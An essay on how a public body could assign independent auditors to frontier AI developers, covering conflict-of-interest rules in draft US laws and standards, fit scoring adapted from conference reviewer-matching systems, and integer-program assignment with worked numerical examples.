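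Joint research is the nearest equivalent to co-authorship, but copying the conference rule would exclude well-qualified auditors. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published joint work on training models not to scheme. Under a two-year rule like the security conference's, Apollo could not test OpenAI's models for scheming, the work it is best known for, until late 2027. A narrower rule would bar Apollo only from judging the training method it had worked on, and would lower its matching score for other tests of OpenAI's models.

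Free model access is different because an auditor can hardly work without it. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but uses free access and computing credits. Access that every auditor in the pool gets on the same terms should not count against any of them. Unusually early access to a new model, or credits that an auditor spends on its own research, is closer to a gift.

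Shared funders are harder to trace. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded independent work on AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head joined OpenAI's board. A researcher funded by the foundation had no contract with OpenAI and might have had nothing to declare. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, proposes that auditors be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and outside donors, that no auditor depend on a single funder, and that developers hold no seats on auditors' boards. The rule against depending on a single funder would help most where a foundation has invested in a developer.

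Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the US House of Representatives, a large private developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so within the previous five years. The Under Secretary could compare those names with the funding sources that IVOs must report. The comparison would miss a 4% stake, which would be worth $20 billion in a $500 billion company. For publicly traded developers the threshold is 50%, so the comparison would miss almost every outside investor.

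A tie to a rival can bias an audit against the developer, since an auditor with shares in one developer may gain when another gets a bad report. The rules still have to allow ordinary audit work for rivals. If each auditor could work for only one developer, a pool of eight auditors could supply two each to only four of the six developers.

Developers who share an auditor may worry more about leaks than about bias. Companies planning a merger reduce this risk with "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits could do the same. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest contractual cooling-off periods as another way to protect a developer's intellectual property when auditors work in its offices. These would presumably stop an auditor's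 employee from going straight to work for one of the developer's competitors.

The last tie in the table has no real counterpart in older kinds of auditing. Auditors use AI models to write tests and read transcripts, and the best model for the job may belong to the developer under audit. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, according to Charnock and colleagues. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) documents one source of bias: models acting as judges can score their own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. Excluding the auditor would not help, because its replacement might use the same model. A sensible rule would require a second model from another company, or a person, to check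 a sample of the judgements.

### How the laws and standards word it

A researcher might have left OpenAI eight months ago, still hold shares she cannot sell, and now lead audits at a small nonprofit. Whether the nonprofit could audit OpenAI with her in charge depends on which conflict-of-interest rules apply.

The Illinois General Assembly's draft of May 2026 forbids a developer from retaining an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same wording for its compliance audit. Neither text defines a financial interest, and both apply the ban to the auditor as an organisation. On a plain reading, a nonprofit that owns no OpenAI shares could therefore audit OpenAI even if one of its researchers owns some. The audit report would disclose the researcher's shares, because it must list the people involved and any conflicts they have. Readers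 could use this to decide how far to trust the report, but it would come too late to help anyone choose an auditor.

The FRONTIER Act requires more of IVOs and leaves more undecided. An applicant must demonstrate its independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if a material change compromises that independence. A senior official at the IVO must also sign each assessment report to certify that the IVO is free from conflicts. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the regulations that would determine what counts as a conflict. These regulations must also require IVOs to audit their own staff and leaders. Depending on what they say about conflicts, the researcher's shares might be harmless or might lead the nonprofit to lose its licence.

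A tie to OpenAI rules out only one pair in the matching problem, but an auditor that fails the test of independence from the industry is unavailable to all six developers. Read strictly, that test might even exclude organisations that depend on developers' fees, as most IVOs presumably would. Under California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, organisations must also show independence before the state designates them as IVOs, though Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not require any developer to use one.

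AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, applies its recusal rule to individuals. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must step aside if they or their families hold direct equity in the company. The researcher would have to leave the audit, but her colleagues could continue. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also bans pay that depends on the results and requires auditors to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. People from METR and other evaluation organisations helped write the standard, so it shows which rules auditors themselves think they can accept.

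Brundage and colleagues would let the researcher stay on the team but not lead it. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company and require them to disclose indirect ties. Everyone else would only have to disclose their equity, so the proposal is looser than AEF-1 for junior staff and specialists. The researcher might also still be in a cooling-off period, but Brundage and colleagues do not say how long that period should last. The audit clauses of the Illinois draft and the July bill do not include a cooling-off period.

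Brundage and colleagues also call for public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. An assigning body could consult a register before making assignments, whereas a disclosure in a finished report would come too late. California may end up with a similar register. AB 1405, a companion law to SB 813, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and the state could ask them to list their ties when they register.

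### Strict rules and a small pool

Each exclusion may be reasonable by itself, but together they could leave too few auditors. Suppose the pool has eight auditors, each audit needs two, and any given auditor conflicts with any given developer with probability *p*, independently of all the other pairs. A developer is short of auditors if fewer than two remain eligible, which happens with probability

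*p*⁸ + 8(1 − *p*)*p*⁷.

The first term is the chance that all eight have conflicts, and the second is the chance that exactly one does not. When *p* is 0.5, the sum is 9/256, or 3.5%. The chance that at least one of six developers is short is then 1 − (1 − 9/256)⁶, or 19%.

| Chance that a pair conflicts | Average number of eligible auditors | Chance that a given developer is short | Chance that at least one of six is short |
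|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 11% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 26% | 83% |

The average number of eligible auditors is a poor guide to the risk of a shortage. If each auditor has a 0.6 probability of conflicting with a given developer, a developer has more than three eligible auditors on average, yet there is almost an even chance that at least one of the six developers has fewer than two. Shortages are more likely when auditors specialise. If only three of the eight auditors can test for biological risk, and each conflicts with probability 0.5, a given developer is short of biology auditors half the time. The chance that all six developers have enough is 1 in 64.

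The independence assumption is a simplification because real conflicts will cluster. Suppose each auditor is either clear of all six developers or tied to all six, perhaps because of who funds the auditor. With *p* at 0.5, the chance that at least one developer is short falls from 19% to 3.5%, but if one is short, all six are. Conflicts could also cluster around particular developers. Suppose three developers are older companies where many auditors used to work, and have a conflict probability of 0.7, while the other three have a probability of 0.3. The average is still 0.5, but the chance that at least one developer is short rises to 59%.

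Because the risk rises so steeply, relaxing a few rules can reduce it a lot. Lowering the exclusion rate from 0.6 to 0.5 removes one exclusion in six and cuts the chance of a shortage somewhere from 49% to 19%. The easiest exclusions to drop are those for fund holdings, for audit work at rivals, and for staff who can step aside. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may have to depart from normal practice because there are so few experts, but want them to justify any departures and disclose them prominently. The assigning body should decide in advance which exclusions it would waive first, because otherwise it will have to decide with a particular auditor and developer in mind, and probably under a deadline.

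Strict exclusions also give developers a way to get rid of auditors they dislike. A developer could create a conflict by hiring one of an auditor's directors or offering the organisation a research grant. People going through a divorce have similarly consulted the best lawyers in town so that their spouse could not hire them. A developer with four eligible auditors would only need to disqualify three to claim that a second team was impossible to find. Auditors in the pool should therefore need the assigning body's permission before they accept anything new from a developer. The body should also be free to keep an auditor in place when the developer created the tie.

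### Ties that the list misses

Some ties between auditors and developers leave no record. Kalkar and colleagues write that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and they quote other researchers who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. They worry that evaluators and developers' employees also think alike about which risks matter. Two auditors with clean declarations could both share a developer's blind spot without thinking of it as a conflict. A conference chair can send a paper to a reviewer from a different school of thought, but frontier auditing has only a few hundred people, so an assigning body may not find a qualified outsider.

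Nobody hands over the records of other ties, such as shares in a relative's name or an informal promise of a job. The July bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports, so a false statement that an IVO had no conflicts could break the law, but the ban could be enforced only if someone discovered that the statement was false.

Even a complete and honest list covers only the ties that exist before the audit begins. An auditor with no connection to a developer can acquire one on the first day, because it wants the developer to invite it back. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fixed fee does not solve this, since the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Peer reviewers have much less to gain from a favourable review, because they are anonymous.

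Central assignment could take away the developer's say over an auditor's future work, but the developer might still control much of the auditor's access and could offer her a job. An auditor who spends months in a developer's offices will get to know managers who can pay her much more than she earns. The assigning body could make auditors report any job offers they receive during an audit and bar them from joining the developer for a year afterwards. The bar would put off some of the people the pool most needs, who may not want to become auditors if doing so limits where they can work next.

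## Scoring how well an auditor fits an audit

Conflict rules determine which auditors the assigning body may send to a developer, but not which of them would do the job well. Conferences compute fit scores largely from the papers reviewers have written. Auditors publish much less, and most of their reports are confidential. The assigning body could easily copy the calculation, but it would need different data.

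### From a reviewer's papers to a number

The early scores came from counting words. The software joins a reviewer's past papers into one long document and works out how often each word appears in it. Charlin and Zemel (2013), in *The Toronto Paper Matching System*, give the basic score of reviewer *r* for paper *p* as

*s*(*r*, *p*) = Σ log *f*ᵣ(*w*), summed over every word *w* in the paper,

where *f*ᵣ(*w*) is the share of the reviewer's own words that are *w*. If one reviewer has used "protein" once in every 200 words and another once in every 10,000, each appearance of "protein" in the submission adds −5.3 to the first reviewer's score and −9.2 to the second's. A word that a reviewer had never used would give a score of minus infinity, so the software blends each reviewer's word frequencies with those of the whole collection. The less a reviewer has written, the more the blend relies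 on the collection.

Each word in a paper adds a negative number to the score, so long papers get lower scores from every reviewer. This does not affect how reviewers rank for a single paper. But the gaps between reviewers' scores are also larger for long papers, so these papers would have more influence on an assignment that adds up scores across papers. Dividing each score by the paper's length mostly fixes this.

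Comparing word counts misses the similarity between papers that discuss the same thing in different words. Newer systems use embeddings, in which a neural network turns a title and abstract into a list of several hundred numbers, and similar papers get similar lists. SPECTER, a widely used embedding model, was trained to give similar lists to papers that cite each other. The software then compares the submission with each of the reviewer's past papers, usually by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and equals 1 when they point the same way.

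That gives one score per past paper, but the conference needs one per reviewer. Taking the highest is risky. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specialist in retrieval-augmented generation (letting a language model look things up before it answers) who once co-authored a paper on graph learning. That one paper could put her near the top of the list for every graph paper. Averaging over all her papers would instead penalise her for having broad interests. A common compromise is to average her three highest scores.

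### Adding subject areas and bids

Conferences usually combine text scores with what reviewers report about themselves. For AAAI 2021, Leyton-Brown and colleagues used two text scores, one from the Toronto system (*T*) and one from the Association for Computational Linguistics (*A*), and a keyword score (*K*) from the subject areas that authors and reviewers had picked. They combined them as

fit score = (¼*T* + ¼*A* + ½*K*)ᵇ,

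where *b* depends on the reviewer's bid, a statement of how much she wants to review the paper. It was 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". The part in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so an exponent below 1 raises it and an exponent of 20 nearly wipes it out.

About 40% of reviewers had at least one piece of data missing. The formula shifted the weight to the scores that were available, and used keywords alone for a reviewer with no text scores. The three scores also had to be on the same scale to be added together. A program chair read a random selection of reviewer-paper pairs and graded each from bad to excellent, and the team fitted every raw score to those grades. The team still miscalibrated the first version and had to change the assignment shortly after releasing it.

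Leyton-Brown and colleagues write that the exponent gives bids more influence as expertise rises, so that reviewers cannot use bids to get papers they are plainly unqualified to review. But positive bids mostly raise low scores more than high ones. An eager bid raises a score of 0.8 to 0.95 and a score of 0.1 to 0.56, and only scores very close to zero stay low. An eager reviewer with almost no relevant expertise would therefore outrank a reviewer who scored 0.5 and had not bid.

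Reviewers who are eager to read a paper are usually curious about it, although some bid to help their friends. An assigning body should be even more wary of bids, because an auditor who is eager to audit a particular developer may be thinking of the fee. It would be safer to let auditors bid on kinds of work and times of year, such as biology tests in the spring, without naming developers, and to use the bids only to choose between auditors who are about equally suitable.

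Charlin and Zemel distinguish a reviewer's interest in a paper from her expertise. They suggest running the assignment once with the text scores, then asking reviewers to rate their own expertise on the papers they are about to get. If a reviewer says she cannot judge one of them, the chair learns of the mistake in time to fix it. An assigning body could show auditors a provisional assignment in the same way. It should give more weight to an auditor's refusal on grounds of competence than to an assurance that it can do the job, because an auditor that refuses is turning down paid work.

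### How accurate the scores are

For a long time nobody could say which scoring method was best, because conferences keep their data private. For *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) collected 477 ratings by asking 58 researchers to list papers they had read in the past year and rate their expertise in reviewing each one from 1 to 5. The software was tested on predicting which of two papers rated by the same person she was better qualified to review.

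In an easy pair, the researcher rated herself 4 or higher on one paper and 2 or lower on the other. In a hard pair, she rated herself at least 4 on both papers, but higher on one than the other. Random guessing would get half the pairs of each kind wrong.

| Method | Errors on easy pairs | Errors on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, titles and abstracts | 20% | 38% |
| Word counts, full text | 16% | 36% |
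| General-purpose embeddings (ELMo) | 30% | 43% |
| SPECTER | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER with several embeddings per paper | 12% | 40% |

The scores are fairly good at keeping papers away from reviewers in the wrong specialty, but not much better than guessing at ranking reviewers within the right one. The error rates may be somewhat high because Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged participants to include papers that the software might score wrongly. The sample was also small, and 40% of participants came from Carnegie Mellon University.

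Word counts from full papers did surprisingly well. They tied with the best embeddings, which could process only titles and abstracts, on a combined measure that penalises mistakes by how far apart the two ratings are. Using more text from each paper helped, but using more papers per reviewer stopped helping after about eight. Eight substantial public reports by an auditor might therefore be enough for the software, though few auditors have that many on any one subject.

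Language models have not clearly improved on these methods. In the journal version of the same study, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf models did worse than the specialised algorithms. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for two 2025 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. On the gold-standard data, both models ordered about 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 72% for word counts. Both did much worse on LR-Bench, a newer set of 1,055 self-ratings that Liu and colleagues collected by email for papers from 2024 and 2025.

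LR-Bench includes pairs of reviewers for the same paper, and comparing them is closer to choosing between two auditors for one audit. On these pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 50% of the time and Qwen3-Max 48%, while a method based on word counts was right 66% of the time. Ties may partly explain the models' low accuracy, because a model that gives both reviewers four out of five is not counted as right, even though it hasn't scored the wrong one higher. Both models are also well behind the best current ones.

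The system Yang and colleagues trained for the task got 75% of these pairs right, and SPECTER, from 2020, got 73%. The test had only about 150 such pairs, so the gap is about three pairs, but the new system had a clearer lead when larger mistakes counted for more.

Their most useful finding for auditing is that the model Qwen3.5-Plus was right more often about the reviewers it approved when it had to check for specific expertise. Asked directly whether a reviewer was suitable, it approved 96% of the suitable ones, but only about half of those it approved were suitable, apparently because it relied on a general impression of relevance. When it first had to list the expertise the paper called for and look for each item in the reviewer's publications, 58% of those it approved were suitable.

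### What could stand in for published papers

A reviewer's publications are public, and she wrote most of them long before she knew which papers the conference would ask her to review. Auditors have no equally convenient record. Apollo Research has published a good deal on deception, so it would probably get a high text score for tests of deception. A large accounting firm might score near zero for everything, even checking a company's records, which such firms do for a living. Start-up competitions have a similar problem because their judges often lack publications. A few administrators who know the judges usually assign them by hand.

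Past audit reports would be the closest substitute. Although they are confidential, the assigning body might still be able to read them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would send every report to the Commerce Department, so a government body could score auditors on text that nobody else sees. A private assigning body would need permission from both the auditor and the developer. In either case, an auditor that wasn't chosen could not compare its reports with its rivals'. Scores from past audits would also favour auditors who already had plenty of work. AAAI's treatment of missing data is a good precedent for scoring newcomers on whatever other evidence they have instead of giving them a zero.

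Staff qualifications are easier to collect, and they matter more for an auditor than an organisation's history does. An auditor with twenty employees may have two who understand pathogens, and if both are busy on another audit, the organisation's biology score doesn't reflect the team available. The body should therefore score the named team that would do the work, and score it again if someone leaves. Text methods could help, since many specialists came from universities and have published papers. A virologist's papers would show her knowledge of viruses, but not her ability to elicit information about them from a language model.

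The body that assigns auditors could compare applicants' methods by asking each applicant to run a sample of its tests on the same openly available model. If one team gets the model to complete a task that another team reported the model could not do, the second team's methods are probably too weak. These results would be more direct evidence than a list of degrees, but collecting them takes time, and methods that work on an open model may fail on a newer one with better safeguards.

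When an audit requires security clearance, the body should rule out any team without it, as it would for a conflict of interest, rather than award points for clearance. A team without clearance cannot do an audit that involves classified information about weapons, however good its scientists are, but a weighted sum would let their skill make up for the missing clearance. A team that has to run an AI agent through thousands of attempts also needs enough computing power and software, but having ten times as much as the audit requires should not improve its score.

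Auditors' ratings of their own expertise are the least reliable substitute, although self-ratings work best in peer review. Researchers treat reviewers' self-ratings as the gold standard because exaggerating only brings a reviewer more unpaid work. An auditor may win a million-dollar contract by exaggerating, so the body would need evidence for every claim.

The pool is also too small for the body to train a scoring model or test one properly. Eight auditors rated on five skills would produce only 40 ratings. Even with 477 ratings, Stelmakh and colleagues could only narrow the best algorithm's error on their combined measure to between 0.18 and 0.30, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A short written scale for each skill, with examples of the evidence needed for each level, would be less sophisticated but easier to defend.

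### When an audit needs several skills

A single fit score can hide the lack of an essential skill. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (Pan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who has written extensively on a paper's topic but only as a theorist, when the paper needs someone who can judge experiments. Their system uses a language model to list each reviewer's topics, methods and applications separately, then scores each list against the corresponding list for the paper.

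The problem gets worse when the assigning body chooses a team. Suppose an audit needs expertise in biology and cybersecurity, and three auditors are available. Each auditor has a skill level between 0 and 1 in each subject, and its fit score is the average of the two.

| Auditor | Biology | Cyber | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

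If the body wants two auditors and adds up their fit scores, it will choose A and B, the two biology specialists. Nobody on the team could then test the model's hacking skills properly. A coverage score avoids this by asking how good the best person on the team is at each skill:

coverage = Σ *w*ₖ × (the highest level of skill *k* in the team),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of skill *k*, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the three possible teams compare as follows.

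| Team | Sum of fit scores | Best biology | Best cyber | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The team of A and C scores highest on coverage by a wide margin because C brings a skill that A lacks, while B's knowledge of biology adds nothing once A is on the team.

With some weights, a pair that is weak in one subject can still score higher than a pair that is strong in both. If biology gets a weight of 0.9, for example, A and B have a coverage of 0.83, while B and C have 0.80. So the body should also set a minimum for every skill the audit requires. A minimum of 0.6 would exclude A and B whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues use a milder rule, in which a reviewer is suitable only if she has evidence of expertise in at least one core subject and one other.

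Coverage also doesn't increase when a second team examines the same subject, so a body that wants two independent biology teams has to require two separately. If the body splits the work into a biology audit and a cyber audit, each audit gets its own score. Coverage therefore matters mainly for work that is hard to split, such as a review of the whole company or the choice of a lead auditor and its specialists.

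A large firm can score well on coverage by claiming to do everything. In peer review, Pan and colleagues address this with a second measure that penalizes reviewers who list many generic interests. It divides the number of matching items by the number of distinct items across the two lists. For an audit that needs three skills, a specialist that offers three and matches two scores 2/4, or 0.5. A firm that offers fifteen and matches all three scores 3/15, or 0.2. The penalty is reasonable for one researcher, who can hardly be an expert in fifteen fields, but a firm with a thousand employees might have experts in all of them. The body should therefore ask the firm for evidence of the three skills and ignore the other twelve.

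### Whether an expert panel would be enough

With so few auditors, a panel of experts in the field could judge fit directly. Rating twelve auditors on five skills takes 60 judgements, which five experts could probably make in a day or two. In *Reviewer Assignment Problem*, a survey of 103 publications, Aksoy, Yanik and Amasyali (2023) note that small conferences can assign reviewers by hand and that journal editors routinely do. Journals are a fair comparison because their papers, like model releases, arrive one at a time.

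Aksoy and colleagues object to assigning reviewers by hand mainly because it takes too long and lets in subjective or biased judgement. Time would be a minor problem with twelve auditors, but bias could be worse than at a conference, because in such a small field the panel's members would have worked with some candidates and competed with others.

An assigning body should use the panel, but require its members to score the auditors. Each member would rate the auditors on every skill separately and cite the evidence before hearing what the others thought. The scale should be coarse, perhaps 0 to 3, and two teams at the same level should count as equally suitable. Software that reads thousands of papers gets more than a third of the hard pairs wrong, and there is little reason to think a panel could tell a score of 0.82 from 0.79.

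Auditors who know the scale will write their applications to suit it, and the panel will sometimes be wrong. But a written score lets a losing auditor respond to the panel's reasons. An auditor that got 1 out of 3 for cyber security because it had shown no such work since 2024 can send in the work it did in 2025. It could do little except complain if the panel had told it only that another team was a better fit.

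## Computing the assignment, with a worked example

Once the assigning body has its fit scores, excluded pairs and load caps, it can calculate which auditors to assign. Conference software already does this to match reviewers with papers, and the mathematics is almost the same for audits. With only a few auditors, the calculation is small enough to do by hand.

### The integer program

Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the fit score of auditor *i* for audit *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if that auditor gets that audit and 0 if it doesn't. Audit *j* needs *d*ⱼ auditors, and auditor *i* can take at most *c*ᵢ audits. The task is to

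maximise Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, summed over every auditor and audit,

subject to these conditions:

- Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = *d*ⱼ for every audit *j*, so that each audit gets the number of auditors it needs;
- Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *c*ᵢ for every auditor *i*, so that nobody exceeds a load cap;
- *x*ᵢⱼ = 0 for every excluded pair;
- *x*ᵢⱼ = 0 or 1 for every other pair.

This problem is an integer program, which means its unknowns must be whole numbers. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for assigning conference reviewers in nearly the same form. The problem is feasible if at least one assignment meets all the conditions, however low its total score.

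### Five auditors and four developers

In this invented example, developers W, X, Y and Z each need two auditors, and auditors A to E can each take at most two audits. The scores are more precise than a real panel could justify, to make the trade-offs easier to see.

| Auditor | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
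| E | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The developers have eight places to fill, and the auditors could fill ten. The next table shows the best assignment if there are no conflicts of interest, and the best one if A, B and C all have conflicts with W.

| Developer | No conflicts | A, B and C have conflicts with W |
|---|---|---|
| W | A, B (17) | D, E (9) |
| X | A, B (17) | A, B (17) |
| Y | C, D (14) | A, C (15) |
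| Z | D, E (13) | D, E (13) |
| Total | 61 | 54 |

Without conflicts, Y would do better with A than with D, but A would then have to leave W or X, and the total would drop to 60. The total would also be 60 if Y asked first and the body gave each developer the best pair still available. Handling the requests together raises the total by only one point in this example.

The conflicts matter much more. W's total falls from 17 to 9, while Y gains a point because W no longer takes up A's time. The developer with the most ties to the pool gets the auditors with the least expertise, although each exclusion was meant to make its audit more trustworthy.

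If D also had a conflict with W, only E would remain eligible to audit W. W needs two auditors, so no assignment would be feasible, even though the pool could still fill ten places.

### Why the basic version is easy to solve

Each developer could have any of ten pairs of auditors, so the example has only 10,000 combinations to check, including those that break a load cap. A conference has far too many to check, but its software can let each *x*ᵢⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, as though an auditor could fill half a place. This turns the integer program into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. For the basic assignment problem, the linear program always has a best solution in whole numbers, although relaxing other integer programs often produces unusable fractions.

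The reason is that the software can remove fractions without lowering the total. Suppose A and C each fill half a place at W and half a place at Y. Together they contribute half of 9 + 7 + 7 + 8, or 15.5. Moving A entirely to W and C entirely to Y leaves everyone's workload unchanged and contributes 17, while the opposite move contributes 14. The split is the average of the two, so at least one of the moves must score at least as high. Longer chains of fractions work the same way, and the software can repeat the step until no fractions are left. The property behind this is called total unimodularity. Xu, Fang and colleagues write on the NeurIPS blog that OpenReview's default assignment method uses this linear program.

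The problem stays easy to solve with some extra rules. Kobren, Saha and McCallum (2019), in *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints*, note that conferences can set a minimum load for each reviewer as well as a maximum. A rule against using two auditors from the same group on one audit is also easy to add if each auditor belongs to only one group. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) uses a linear program for a rule of this kind. If A and B had the same parent company, keeping them off the same audit would lower the best total in the example from 61 to 58.

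Other rules make the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Overlapping ties can do this, as when A shares a funder with B and B shares staff with C. The coverage scores described earlier can too, because an auditor's value then depends on who else is on the team. Kobren and colleagues show that requiring a minimum total score for every paper also makes it NP-hard.

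A minimum for each individual score is easy to compute but often leaves no feasible assignment. In the example with three conflicts, a minimum of 5 would rule out E for W, just as another conflict would.

### Raising the worst-served developer's score

An assignment with the highest total score can still be very uneven. Kobren and colleagues imagine four papers that need two reviewers each, and four reviewers who can take two papers each. Two reviewers score 0.9 on every paper, and the other two score 0.1. If the strong reviewers work together, two papers get 1.8 each and the other two get 0.2 each. If each strong reviewer works with a weak one, every paper gets 1.0. The total is 4.0 either way, so the basic program does not favor the more even assignment.

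In *PeerReview4All*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2021) instead try to maximize the lowest total that any paper receives. Solving this exactly is NP-hard even with only two reviewers per paper and three possible scores, so their algorithm approximates the solution.

The algorithm starts with no permitted pairs and adds them one by one, from the highest score down, until every paper can have one reviewer. It fills the remaining places in the same way. It then starts again with two reviewers per paper in the first stage, and keeps raising that number until it reaches the full number. It keeps the attempt in which the worst-served paper does best. It fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats the process for the remaining papers, so the second-worst-served paper also benefits.

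If each paper needs λ reviewers, the algorithm guarantees the worst-served paper at least 1/λ of the best total that any assignment could give its worst-served paper. With two auditors per audit, that would be half, which is a fairly weak guarantee. The algorithm did much better in tests on conference data. The table compares it with the assignment with the highest total score. Conferences use different score scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

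| Conference data | Worst-served paper, highest-total method | Worst-served paper, PeerReview4All | Change in average paper's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −2% |
| MIDL 2018 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −2% |
| CVPR 2017 | 0 | 0.77 | −6% |
| CVPR 2018 | 1.37 | 12.68 | −3% |

Other researchers had reconstructed the ICLR data from public records, and Stelmakh and colleagues calculated that their algorithm reached at least 98% of the best possible result on that data. Kobren and colleagues ran the other three tests. At CVPR 2017, the highest-total method gave at least one paper reviewers with no measured expertise in its subject. PeerReview4All fixed this, with modestly worse matches for the average paper.

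Higher scores do not guarantee better decisions, so Stelmakh and colleagues also ran an experiment using questions with known answers. They asked online workers to identify national flags, estimated each worker's knowledge of each region from some of the answers, and assigned three workers to each remaining flag. The majority answer was wrong 10.5% of the time with PeerReview4All, 11.3% with the highest-total method and 39.4% with random assignment. The choice between the two algorithms mattered far less than using the scores at all.

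In the auditing example without conflicts, Z already has its best possible pair, so PeerReview4All could not raise the lowest total above 13. It would then raise Y from 14 to 15, which would lower W or X by two points and bring the overall total to 60. With the three conflicts, it could not help W, because only D and E are eligible and every feasible assignment gives W exactly 9. Fairness algorithms help a badly served paper by moving better reviewers to it, but here the conflict rules bar the better auditors from W.

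### How conferences solve it at scale

Leyton-Brown and colleagues built a system called Large Conference Matching for AAAI 2021. They later tested it on 6,729 papers and 8,964 reviewers from that conference, which make about 60 million possible pairs. The system treats many rules as soft constraints, so an assignment can break a rule but loses points for it. For example, an assignment scores higher if each paper has an experienced reviewer and reviewers from different parts of the world, and if reviewers who have been co-authors are not put on the same paper.

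To keep the problem manageable, the software considered only the fifty best papers for each reviewer and the fifty best reviewers for each paper. It first solved the problem without the co-author rule, then added the rule only for the pairs that had broken it and solved again. Ten rounds of this took 52 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for the simpler method AAAI had used the year before. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that their system put 118 pairs of past co-authors on the same paper, down from 509 under the older method. Together, the soft constraints lowered the average score by about 2%.

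Cui and colleagues have since made this kind of matching much faster. On artificial data for 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers, their method took 18 minutes and reached 97.4% of the highest possible total. The Leyton-Brown method took nearly five hours, and the basic linear program took about ten minutes. AAAI adopted Cui and colleagues' method for its 2026 conference because of the growing number of papers and the risk of manipulated bids.

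An assigning body would not need this engineering. On data from a conference with 601 papers and 213 reviewers, Cui and colleagues solved the basic problem in about three seconds and the version with soft constraints in under five. Assigning a year's audits would be a much smaller problem, so the body could use rules that make it NP-hard and still expect an exact answer almost immediately.

It should also avoid the approximations that conferences use to save time. Kobren and colleagues' main algorithm can, in theory, exceed a load cap by one. A reviewer with six papers might hardly notice a seventh, but a third audit would add 50% to the workload of an auditor with a cap of two.

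### Finding shortages and dealing with them

The calculation is more useful to an assigning body for finding shortages than for adding a point or two to the total. Counting each developer's eligible auditors separately can miss these shortages. Suppose auditors A, B and C had conflicts with developers X and Y as well as W. W, X and Y would each still have two eligible auditors, D and E, and the whole pool could still fill ten places. But the three developers need six places filled, and D and E can fill only four. Software can find the shortage before any work begins and identify the developers and auditors involved. An official who handled the requests one at a time might not notice it until the third developer needed its team.

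AAAI let each paper have at most, rather than exactly, the target number of reviewers, so the software could always return an assignment. The organisers then filled any gaps by hand, and for the median paper they could choose from 1,446 reviewers above the minimum score.

If an assigning body did the same, the fit scores would determine which developers got too few auditors. With W, X and Y all relying on D and E, the total score is highest when W gets both auditors and X and Y get one each. Giving Y both, and W and X one each, would score only one point less. The body should make that choice itself, based on which developer's models are most dangerous, and report the missing auditors as a shortage.

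When no assignment is feasible, the body can recruit another auditor, waive a conflict and disclose it, or use government staff. For W, whose only eligible auditor is E, the body can use the program to see what each possible waiver would achieve.

| Conflict waived | W's auditors | W's total | Total for all four developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, E | 13 | 57 |
| B | B, E | 12 | 57 |
| C | C, E | 11 | 56 |
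| D | D, E | 9 | 54 |

Waiving A's conflict gives W the best team, but it helps the four developers no more than waiving B's, because X and Y also want A. The program has no information about how serious each tie is. If A holds shares in W and D's only tie is an old consulting contract, the body might reasonably waive D's conflict and accept the weaker team. The public report should then name the tie and explain why the body couldn't avoid it.

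Recruiting leaves the conflict rules intact. Even a newcomer that scored only 6 for W would make the problem feasible and give W a total of 10, more than W would get if D's conflict were waived. But the body would have to find and vet the newcomer, which could take months in a field this small.

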